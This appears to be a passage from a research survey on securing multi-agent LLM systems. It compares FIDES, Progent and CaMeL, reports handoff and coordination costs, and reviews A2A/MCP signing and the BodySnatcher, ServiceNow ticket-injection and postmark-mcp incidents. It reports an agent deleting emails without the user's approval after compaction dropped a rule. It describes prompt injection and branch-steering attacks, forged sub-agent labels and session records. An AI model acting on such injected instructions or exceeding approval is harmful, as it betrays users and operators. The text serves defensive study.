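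CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, but the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's input untrusted, FIDES stores the data and shows the planner only a variable name. Costa and colleagues explain how this works when a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one:

1. FIDES fetches the emails and hides their text behind a variable.
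2. A quarantined model answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner looks at this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, and the planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

The strictest policy would block the last step because the planner has seen an answer that depends on untrusted text. FIDES can allow an exception for yes-or-no answers, which carry only one bit and are very unlikely to convey an instruction. A stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar.

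The main AgentDojo tests used GPT-4o and left out the restriction to short answers, which few of the tasks needed. The last four columns give the percentage of harmless tasks completed:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
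| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner is the ordinary agent under the same policies. Average completion across the four areas falls from about 84% with the undefended agent to 50% with FIDES. The loss is smaller with a stronger model. Without policies, FIDES came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent when both used OpenAI's o1, and within 23.7% when both used GPT-4o.

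The findings of zero successful attacks depend on some choices that favour the defence. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting them. They also labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That is a sensible way to test whether the policies work once the labels are right, but an operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

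### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict tool calls without tracking data. Progent compares each call with a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. Suppose the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

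1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for the extra tools, which need approval because they give the agent more power.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model then narrows the Slack rule to messages for that name, and Progent applies the change automatically.
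4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for outgoing email, the change again needs approval.

A solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas, decides whether a change needs approval. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

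This resembles the narrowing of grants in Ghosh's protocol, except that Progent lets someone approve a wider set of rules during the task.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that it maintained task completion both with and without attacks. In this test, they automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. The initial rules alone reduced the success rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules that the model wrote before it read anything hostile.

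With human approval, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would refuse dangerous rules, such as permission to send money to anyone.

Progent seems to lose fewer tasks than FIDES because it doesn't check what influenced a call. If its rules allow a payment to a certain recipient, the agent can pay after reading an untrusted invoice. But a hostile invoice can then influence any detail the rules leave open, such as the amount.

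### What a label adds to a signature

Unlike a signature, which records who sent a value, a data-flow label records what influenced it. If A copied the $120 in the refund example from a customer's planted email, a label would mark the amount as untrusted, so B could refuse to pay it. The evidence in Ghosh's protocol supports A's claims about particular events, whereas a label covers everything that A's software recorded as an influence, including sources A might leave out of its claims.

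Labels also help prevent leaks through permitted channels, which isolation does not stop. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a system that tracks where data came from can allow the mail tool but block a particular message because of the origin of its contents.

But B can rely on a label to record what influenced a value only if A couldn't have changed the label. A hijacked model that wrote its own labels would mark everything as trusted, so conventional code outside the model has to attach them. When a labelled value travels to another machine, a signature from that code can prevent a relay from altering or removing the label, so labels and signatures work best together.

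### Permitted actions, faulty policies and false text

A hijacked module can still do harm by choosing the wrong permitted action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, calls one form of this "branch steering". Web pages vary, so the planning model has to write a program with many branches, and an attacker can use a misleading button to send the agent down the wrong one without adding an instruction.

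*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested these attacks on 101 tasks. They succeeded on 94.4% of tasks with ordinary agents and 89.5% with agents that had separate planning and quarantined models, so the separation hardly helped. Fixing in advance which values and destinations each branch could use reduced successful attacks to zero and kept 97% of the performance on harmless tasks. This fix works when the planner can tell beforehand which destinations are safe.

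It is harder to apply when every option is legitimate, as with the overpriced headphones in the tests of AP2. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attacker from making an agent favour one valid product over another. They left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo results. Both attacks steered the agent to a different hotel.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write. It adds that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax a rule. The solver ensures that somebody must approve such a change, but it can't determine whether approving it is wise.

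None of the three systems ensures that text is true. In the Project X example, the hostile email could make the quarantined model report that the project is on schedule when it isn't. The program would run as planned and send the summary to the right person, but the manager would be misinformed. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient. That policy would also block an accurate summary, because it would depend on the same emails.

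### The labour of writing rules and the tasks that fail

Critics can object that somebody has to write all the labels and policies for these systems, and that many useful tasks depend on untrusted text. The designers answer the first objection fairly well. Progent's language model writes the rules, and only 6% of the changes it proposed on AgentDojo needed approval. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring many labels from existing information, such as an email's list of recipients. CaMeL's planning model needs a description of the data each tool returns, but Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that operators have to write each description only once.

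Their reply about failed tasks is weaker. Better models make fewer mistakes with variables and programs, which explains much of the improvement with o1. But some tasks fail because the policies forbid what the user asked for. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and acting on its instructions, and Costa and colleagues say that FIDES blocks most of these by design. Other systems have the same difficulty. TypeGuard, which Garby and colleagues cite, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them. Its designers write that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

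Garby and colleagues get around this with endorsement, which lets the planning model permit a particular untrusted value to be used in a sensitive action before it reads any untrusted data. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies enabled. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

Both successful attacks came from the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the system would have blocked the attack, but also the payment the user wanted. The CaMeL paper reports a similar success in its own tests and classes it as outside the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

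Labels can't solve this case because the user has given the file authority over the payment. A signature could help if the user expects the instructions from a particular person. The interpreter could treat the file as trusted only if that person's signature verified, and a replacement file would fail the check.

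## Measured costs for capability and coordination

The SAGA tests showed that cryptography takes very little time compared with running language models. If a task needs ten exchanges between modules and ten model calls of three seconds each, cryptography at SAGA's 7 milliseconds per exchange adds 0.07 seconds to the 30 seconds of model calls, or about 0.2%. This example is only illustrative, and slow key hardware or requests to a distant registry would raise the figure. With ordinary software keys, though, most of the overhead comes from dividing the work between modules that have only the information other modules send them.

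### Facts that a bank's agents failed to pass on

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured how much gets lost between modules when nobody is attacking them. Their agents worked as analysts at a retail bank, checking customers for sanctions and money laundering. In one case, a company that wants an account has a hidden owner, whom the agents have to discover, screen and report. The researchers made 100 variants of five such cases and compared three arrangements:

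- A single agent handles the whole case in one continuous context.
- A pipeline of three agents handles intake, research and the decision. Each agent sees only the previous one's summary.
- An orchestrator gives assignments to subagents, each with its own limited tools, and sees only their written reports.

The table covers the cases where a fact had to cross two boundaries in the divided systems. The last column shows the facts the agents found minus those that were lost.

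| Model | Arrangement | Facts found | Lost at a handoff | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Single agent | 16 | 0 (0%) | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pipeline | 16 | 9 (56%) | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Orchestrator | 26 | 22 (85%) | 4 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Single agent | 27 | 0 (0%) | 27 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Pipeline | 30 | 1 (3%) | 29 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Orchestrator | 18 | 1 (6%) | 17 |

With Qwen, the orchestrator's subagents found more facts than the single agent but passed on very few of them. With gpt-4.1-mini, handoffs lost only 6% of the facts, but the orchestrator setup found fewer facts in the first place, which the loss rate doesn't measure.

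Losing a fact can make the system too lenient or too strict. Qwen's subagents found the hidden owner in 10 runs, but the finding disappeared in 8 of them, so nobody screened the owner. In another case, a customer shared a name with a politician, and the subagents found evidence that they were different people. That evidence disappeared in 14 of 16 runs, and the orchestrator escalated a customer it should have approved.

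These figures are weak estimates of how often real systems fail. The single agent's figure is zero by definition because it has no handoff at which to lose anything. Only 8 of 596 runs met all the bank's requirements, so neither model could really do the job in any arrangement. The test also looks for particular tokens, such as "dob_mismatch" for a mismatched date of birth, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost. Li and Wang acknowledge that they haven't tested frontier models or better instructions for writing handoffs. The difference between the two models they tested suggests that either change could matter a lot.

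### Facts that arrive without their restrictions

A handoff can also keep a fact but drop the rule about who may know it. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration. In one, a person can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the agent must not tell the meeting's coordinator about the lawyer. An agent summarises the conversation for a second agent, which never sees the original.

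A language model then scored each restriction and each necessary fact 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if missing.

| Model | Restrictions, ordinary handoff | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

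The paper's abstract gives lower averages, about 0.80 without compression and 0.57 with the 25-word limit, but the pattern is the same. At 25 words, between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared entirely, while the facts almost never did. A 25-word limit is severe, and GPT-5-mini performed well with 40 words. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 records from another group's benchmark, restrictions scored only 0.28 under compression, so their own scenarios may understate the problem.

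The wording of a restriction made a large difference to whether the second agent revealed the secret. These are the numbers of leaks in 48 trials, counting only exact phrases and known equivalents:

| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
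| Statement that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose", naming the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These leaks also happen when the work isn't divided. When a single agent had the full restrictions without a handoff, GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 trials and DeepSeek in 11. With a handoff that contained the secret and an explicit restriction, GPT-5-mini leaked in two and DeepSeek in one. A clear handoff can therefore protect a secret better than a long conversation in which the restriction is easy to miss. This advantage may be small for the best models, since a stronger model with the raw conversation leaked once in 48 trials.

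### Which tasks gain from several agents

The widest comparison of single and multiple agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. Their four multi-agent arrangements were independent agents whose answers the system simply joined together, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over eight or nine models:

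| Task set | Single agent's success rate | Best multi-agent result | Worst multi-agent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks and arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. The steps in Minecraft tasks have to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. In the multi-agent version, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

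Kim and colleagues also propose as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a task set. The evidence for this threshold is mixed, and the type of task seems a better guide. The threshold predicted the outcome correctly for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. But office tasks were well above the threshold and still gained slightly from debate, while command-line tasks were below it and did 19.2% worse under an orchestrator. The statistical term for the threshold also loses significance after a correction for having only six task sets.

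Coordination also takes time. The average run needed 7.2 model turns with one agent, 27.7 with an orchestrator and 44.3 with the hybrid. At three seconds per turn, the orchestrator's 20 extra turns would add about a minute if they ran one after another.

Larger groups make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that in groups of more than three or four agents, a fixed budget left each agent too little for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study of web development, found that the total number of tokens kept rising as agents were added, although the number used per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

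### How far this applies to modules separated for security

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools to test whether teamwork improves performance. A security design instead separates modules to keep tools and data apart. The payment agent shouldn't read customers' emails, even if doing so would improve its decisions. If two modules are separate because one reads hostile text and the other spends money, an operator can't merge them, even for a task that suits a single agent.

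Separating components doesn't have to require more language models, however. A tool runner or a key-holding signer can be a conventional program that adds a message but no model turns. The multi-agent results are therefore most relevant when a security boundary divides reasoning that one model would otherwise do in one context, and much less relevant to putting a tool in its own process.

Li and Wang's orchestrator is a closer match, because each of its subagents had limited tools and saw only its own assignment. IsolateGPT is too. It kept its accuracy but took roughly twice as long on requests that involved several apps. Neither result supports applying the 70% loss from Minecraft to secure systems in general.

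### The security tax

Some defences reduce cooperation by making agents suspicious of one another. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents. They gave one agent a malicious instruction and recorded whether the group sabotaged the laboratory. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests.

The study compared two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The other, called a vaccine, added a false memory of having handled a malicious request safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses or stays alert, and an active version, in which it also warns the other agents.

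| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted | Harmless requests accepted by GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 91.7% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% | 26.1% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 92.2% |

The first two columns of results are averages over five models. The safety instructions made the models much less likely to accept harmless requests, particularly GPT-4o, which went from accepting nearly all of them to refusing most. The vaccines did not measurably reduce acceptance, and the active vaccine also gave the best protection on average. An operator who measured only the sabotage rate would have had little reason to prefer the vaccines.

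All five models date from 2024, and the attacks were simple. As Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation. An agent can accept every request and still work poorly with others.

Signature checks avoid this drawback because B's code can reject a forged message before B's model reads it, without making the model any warier of A. But strict rules in code can also block legitimate work. The pre-signing checks refused some harmless requests, and CaMeL failed some banking tasks with its policies on.

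### Keys for agents that live five minutes

Each new agent needs an identity that others can verify, and many agents exist only for a single task. Deutsche Telekom's *Zero Trust Identity Management for AI Agents* describes agents that last less than five minutes. According to the paper, organisations may take hours or days to revoke a compromised identity, and the services that issue certificates, hold keys and apply policies become bottlenecks when thousands of agents start at once.

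This is an undated paper from a company that sells security services, and it gives no measurements. It also describes A2A as attaching an integrity tag to every message, although A2A messages carry no integrity fields. Its account of the operating burden is still plausible, and a simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. If 1,000 agents are running at any time and each is replaced with a newly keyed agent every five minutes, the issuer has to produce

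1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.3 identities per second,

or 288,000 a day. Ordinary servers can sign that many certificates easily. A single TPM that took 350 milliseconds per signature, like the one in the keystore tests, would fall behind.

Deutsche Telekom recommends SPIFFE/SPIRE, a framework that automatically issues short-lived identities to programs. Short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation, because a stolen key that lasts five minutes expires long before a slow revocation would take effect. They also make an issuer outage more disruptive, since agents can't renew their keys and a system that fails closed will soon stop working. To attribute old messages in later audits, the operator has to keep a record of which public key belonged to which agent and when.

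An attesting signer like Ghosh's avoids most of this work. A new agent needs a way to prove its identity to the signer, but it doesn't need its own signing key, so the operator has far fewer keys to rotate. Giving each agent its own key takes more administration but limits the damage if a key leaks.

### Messages with no field for the unexpected

Narrow message formats help keep out hidden instructions, but they also leave an honest agent little room to pass on information the designer didn't foresee. Suppose the customer with order 81 tells A that store credit would be better than cash. The refund request has fields only for an amount and an order number, so A can either omit the preference, in which case B pays cash, or refuse to send the request. A designer could add a free-text field for notes, but that would let hidden instructions back in.

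Changing a strict format also takes coordination. Ghosh's receivers reject unknown fields, so an operator who adds a "store credit" field has to update every receiver before any sender uses it. Otherwise, receivers that haven't been updated will reject correct messages with valid signatures because they contain the new field.

A field for the right information doesn't help much if its contents are wrong. *Signed but Not Safe* notes that structured handoffs in Wang and colleagues' experiments didn't reliably do better than free text. Wang and colleagues did get excellent results from a list that stated who could receive each fact, which they derived from the correct answers. They then introduced errors into it and counted the leaks in 48 trials:

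| State of the list | Leaks, GPT-5-mini | Leaks, DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of labels wrong | 2 | 3 |
| 30% of labels wrong | 11 | 15 |
| Permissions reversed | 44 | 38 |

With the permissions reversed, the list was about as bad as having no restriction. In a real system, a language model would probably have to fill in the list, and these experiments don't measure how accurately it would do so. Wang and colleagues suggest refusing to send a handoff when the system isn't confident about the audience, which is safer but leads to more refusals.

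### Shorter contexts, replaceable parts and easier audits

*Signed but Not Safe* gives the usual reasons for dividing work among agents: each agent has a shorter context, and operators can specialise, audit or replace it. The first reason has the best evidence. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites research finding that models use information in the middle of a long input poorly and follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows.

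A single agent on a long task also eventually fills its context window. Its software then replaces the history with a summary. This step, called compaction, can lose rules just as a handoff can. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and tells it not to act until instructed. The agent obeys at first. The summary omits this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent then deletes emails without approval.

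*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that on long tasks, compaction keeps information the agent can reread from disk but drops some of the rules it can't reread. No other method, including one that saved the full history to a file, consistently did better than letting the agent write its own summary.

The single agent's perfect record in Li and Wang's test therefore applies to short cases of at most 25 steps. On a task that lasts for hours, the fair comparison is between an agent that summarises for itself and one that summarises for others. Both need a way to carry the user's rules without relying on a summary. According to *Signed but Not Safe*, a separate channel for constraints restored the rules that compaction had dropped, and reminding agents of the original request at each call reduced unauthorised actions in a study called MasDrift. Conventional code can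 copy the rules or the request, but a module that receives the whole request also receives details that isolation may have been meant to withhold.

A second agent can also catch omissions. Kim and colleagues found that agents overlooked previously established information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases when working alone and in 8.3% under an orchestrator. This seems to conflict with Li and Wang's results, but the two studies used different tasks and models and counted different errors. An orchestrator may notice a gap by comparing several reports, which it can't do when it relies on only one.

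The evidence that parts can be replaced individually is weaker. On web research, Kim and colleagues got better results from a weak orchestrator with strong subagents than from a strong orchestrator with weak subagents, which suggests that an operator could upgrade the subagents first. But orchestrated teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Operators can replace one module at a time, but they need to retest the whole system afterwards.

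The claim about audits rests mostly on argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that every handoff in a sequential pipeline is a natural checkpoint with a simple trail, while a network where any agent can contact any other is the hardest to audit. Li and Wang's cases show why an auditor would need the whole trail, since the agent that wrongly escalated a customer had never received the evidence that cleared them. Li and Wang could trace the loss because their test environment recorded every tool call and which agent made it, without relying on the agents' own accounts.

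## Evidence from deployed systems, incidents and practitioners

Deployed products sign much less than the prototypes do. If an operator connects customer-service agent A to payment agent B with standard software in late 2026, each agent's description may be signed, and AP2 requires signed mandates for purchases. But neither A2A nor MCP requires A to sign a refund request it sends to B.

### What A2A and MCP sign

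A2A lets publishers sign agent cards. *A2A agent cards* on specification.website lists the name, description, version, addresses, capabilities and skills among the required fields, but the signature is optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article on a network company's blog, client programs should verify a signature when a card has one.

The standard also allows unsigned cards, so if an attacker replaces a signed card with an unsigned one, the client may accept it. A client can prevent this by keeping its own list of publishers that always sign, which is how sign-c deals with relays that remove signatures. The operator must also decide whose signatures to accept, where to get the keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when a publisher revokes a key. Without these decisions the signature means little, because an impostor can sign a false card with their own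 key.

The messages themselves have no integrity fields. A signed card can therefore give B the right address for A, but B can't use it to verify a particular message that has passed through a relay or a queue. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows extensions, so developers could use one to add message signatures. But both agents must support the same extension, and A can't count on that when it contacts another organisation's agent.

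With MCP, whether a tool call carries a signature depends on the software that the operator chooses.

Some agent software verifies signatures where messages enter the system. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular open-source framework that people can control through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its gateway handles authentication, signature verification and access control. These checks protect the entry point, but they don't show that the modules behind the gateway verify one another's messages.

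### Sender labels in three coding agents

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are command-line coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each can start sub-agents to do part of a task. When a sub-agent finishes, the surrounding software passes its report to the parent model with a label naming the sender, both as text.

In tests from October 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, had a sub-agent write a false label into its own report, claiming to be a different sender:

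| Product | What the software does with the report | Can the false label pass as a real one? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Indents every line and rewrites the false label | No |
| Gemini CLI | Wraps the report in a JSON string | No |
| Codex CLI | Inserts the report unchanged under a plain-text label | Yes |

They examined only the label and didn't measure whether a false label changed the parent model's behavior. The Codex CLI result therefore shows a weakness but doesn't demonstrate a successful attack.

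None of the three products authenticates the sender, but a signature isn't the obvious fix. The software that delivers the report also started the sub-agent, so it can already identify the report's source. It only has to label that source for the model in a form that the report can't imitate, as the other two products do. Adding a signature to the label wouldn't help because the model can't verify it. Signatures become useful when a report comes from another machine or is stored in a file that someone else can change.

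All three products tested save a record of each session so that the user can resume it later. Li and colleagues added a false entry to this record in the right format, and every product loaded it as a message from the user in eight of eight runs. An authentication tag computed over the record with a shared key would reveal the change, provided that the agent couldn't access the key.

Keeping a key out of reach would be difficult in these products. In all three, a process could read the environment variables of another process that belonged to the same user, and developers often store keys there. In all 45 runs, sub-agents had the same permissions as their parent for writing files outside the project folder. If the parent has broad access, a sub-agent that reads documents has it too, so a hostile document could do as much damage as if the parent had read it.

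The agents also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, but a false date in a note changed none of their actions in 30 runs. A receiver that relies on its model to judge whether a signed message is recent might therefore accept an old one. Ghosh's design avoids this by having conventional code check the time.

These results apply to particular versions of the products, all running the same model without a person at the keyboard. Li and colleagues ran most of the tests that used a real model only five times each. Even when an outcome occurred in all five runs, its true rate could be as low as 57%.

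### An email address accepted as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that companies use for IT support and other office work. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a flaw in it that became known as BodySnatcher. According to ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do anything that user was entitled to do. The entry lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

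AppOmni traces the flaw to two weak identity checks. ServiceNow's chatbot accepted messages from outside programs, including other companies' AI agents, if they presented a secret. But ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so it could not identify the caller. The chatbot then identified the user by email address alone. An outsider who had the secret and an administrator's email address could run AI agents with the administrator's powers.

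ServiceNow could have rejected the outsider's messages if every outside program had signed its messages with its own private key. Shipping the same private key to all customers would not have been enough, because anyone who obtained a copy could have produced valid signatures.

Separate keys would have corrected only the first fault. A signature from a company's chat program identifies the program but not the person using it. To identify that person, ServiceNow needed evidence from the user, such as a login or a grant like the one Alice approves in Ghosh's protocol.

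The platform's newer interface for messages between agents required a login, but the older chatbot interface gave access to the same agents without one. This violates Goujon's condition that every path to an action pass through a correct checkpoint.

AppOmni, which sells protection for such platforms, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The two faults involved, shared secrets and unverified email addresses, are much older problems than AI agents, but the agents made them worse. AppOmni judged that the faults carried relatively little risk until it found that they also gave access to agents that could change records.

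BodySnatcher is a serious weakness that a researcher demonstrated, and ServiceNow fixed it a week after the report. The catalogue entry became public in January 2026 and includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation.

### Genuine agents that recruited one another

AppOmni also found a problem on the same platform that involved no impersonation. ServiceNow's AI agents can find one another and pass on work that they can't do alone. Agents that an operator deploys to the same chat channel join one team by default and can discover each other. AppOmni notes that users often don't realise this.

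In AppOmni's test, the agents followed instructions in the text of a support ticket even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. A user with few permissions had written the ticket, but the agents acted with the privileges of the administrator who had asked for help with it. A simple ticket-reading agent called a more powerful one, and the user obtained the contents of another ticket that they weren't allowed to read.

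Signatures would have made no difference, because both agents were genuine and each request came from the agent that appeared to have sent it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with a second deputy that trusts the first.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. In November, The Hacker News (2025) quoted Aaron Costello, who made the finding, as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings.

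Isolation would have helped more than signatures. AppOmni recommends small teams that contain only the agents a task needs, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that changes records. It also recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool. AppOmni accepts that smaller teams limit the damage but don't prevent the attack.

Both of AppOmni's demonstrations used a record-management agent that ServiceNow supplied to its customers. ServiceNow removed the agent after the BodySnatcher report. Giving the agent fewer powers would have reduced the damage in both cases, even though only one involved a false sender identity.

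### A mail tool that its own publisher turned malicious

The third case was an attack on real users. Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to it published postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the package, 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every email to the developer's server.

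The same developer published the safe versions and the malicious one. If he had signed them all with his own key, the malicious version would have passed the same signature check. A publisher's signature protects users from someone else tampering with a package, but not from theft by the publisher, whether he planned it from the start or decided on it later.

The developer's identity was consistent, but the package's name was misleading. Postmark says in its *Security Alert* that the package impersonated the company and that it had not published its own MCP server on npm, the public library where the package appeared. Requiring packages with Postmark's name to carry its signature would have exposed the impostor, but only to users who knew to look for that signature, and npm had no genuine package for them to compare.

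Approving exact versions would have been more reliable. An operator who approved tools by their hashes, as the keystore system does with documents, could have kept using an earlier version of postmark-mcp until someone reviewed the new one. The malicious change was a single line, so a reviewer comparing the two versions would have had a good chance of seeing it. Hash approval wouldn't have protected anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 and approved it without a careful review.

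The agents saw no sign of a problem because the tool sent each email and reported success. The tool added the extra recipient after the agent had made its request, so checking the request would not have revealed it. If the agent's software had signed the list of intended recipients, a mail server that received the list could have refused any message with an additional address.

Koi's estimate of the damage is very rough, as the company acknowledges. It starts with 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% were in active use, and treats each of those as an organisation that sends 10 to 50 emails a day:

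1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organisations, or 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

Only the first number is a count. One organisation can also download a package many times, so the true total could be far lower.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. The fifteen harmless versions before it covered only two days. These dates suggest that the package had little time to become part of developers' daily work, as Koi says it had. An operator who waited even a month before adopting new packages would probably have avoided this one.

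### Guidance from AWS, Anthropic and NIST

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signing messages that may wait in a queue, where TLS no longer protects them. The sender signs each message through a separate key service, and the receiver verifies the signature before acting on the message.

AWS says that TLS and ordinary authentication are typically enough when two agents communicate directly within one trust zone, a group of components that the operator trusts to a similar degree. It recommends adding signatures when messages cross between zones, carry sensitive data or pass through intermediaries. This advice seems sensible for most traffic, but A and B should probably be in different zones even if one company runs both, because A reads customers' emails and B spends money.

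AWS states that a signature proves which agent sent a message, but its instructions call for one key pair per zone. If five agents in a zone share a signing key, the signature proves only that one of them sent the message. To identify the sender, an operator has to give each agent its own key or keep a reliable record of which agent requested each signature. The instructions also don't mention a nonce, a time limit or a receiver field, so developers have to add their own protection against replayed and misdirected messages.

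AWS claims only that signatures establish a message's origin and integrity, so a hijacked agent can still misuse its access to the key. AWS suggests alarms for unusual signing, such as a sudden rise in volume or a signature from an agent that should only be verifying. These alarms could catch an agent stuck in a loop, but a single false refund request would look like normal use.

According to The Cipher Brief's summary, Anthropic's zero-trust framework for agents calls for each running copy of an agent to have a unique cryptographic identifier. The identifier should last as long as the agent does and appear in its logs and access requests, and the operator should be able to revoke it. An auditor could then tell which copy of A had asked for a refund. AWS's keys don't show this because they cover whole zones.

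An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that this isn't enough when agents work across several companies. The company receiving a request may recognise the agent's identifier but not know which organisation is responsible for it.

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that safeguards inside the model are insufficient on their own and that agents need a stronger identity foundation, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. In September, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence outlined a project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in software development. This is only a plan, so it isn't yet evidence that the methods work.

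The FedScoop article is also an opinion piece, written by Duncan Greatwood, the head of a security company. He warns that contractors who build agents for the US government cannot stop at authentication. He says they must also decide which powers an agent receives, how long it keeps them and which actions remain forbidden.

### Practitioners who don't trust the model

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The practitioners worked in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and government, and either used generative AI to develop software or built it into their products. They largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else, but they disagreed about how to achieve this with a model whose output varies.

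Bosch and colleagues identify four approaches:

- Some practitioners judge a system by its results in use.
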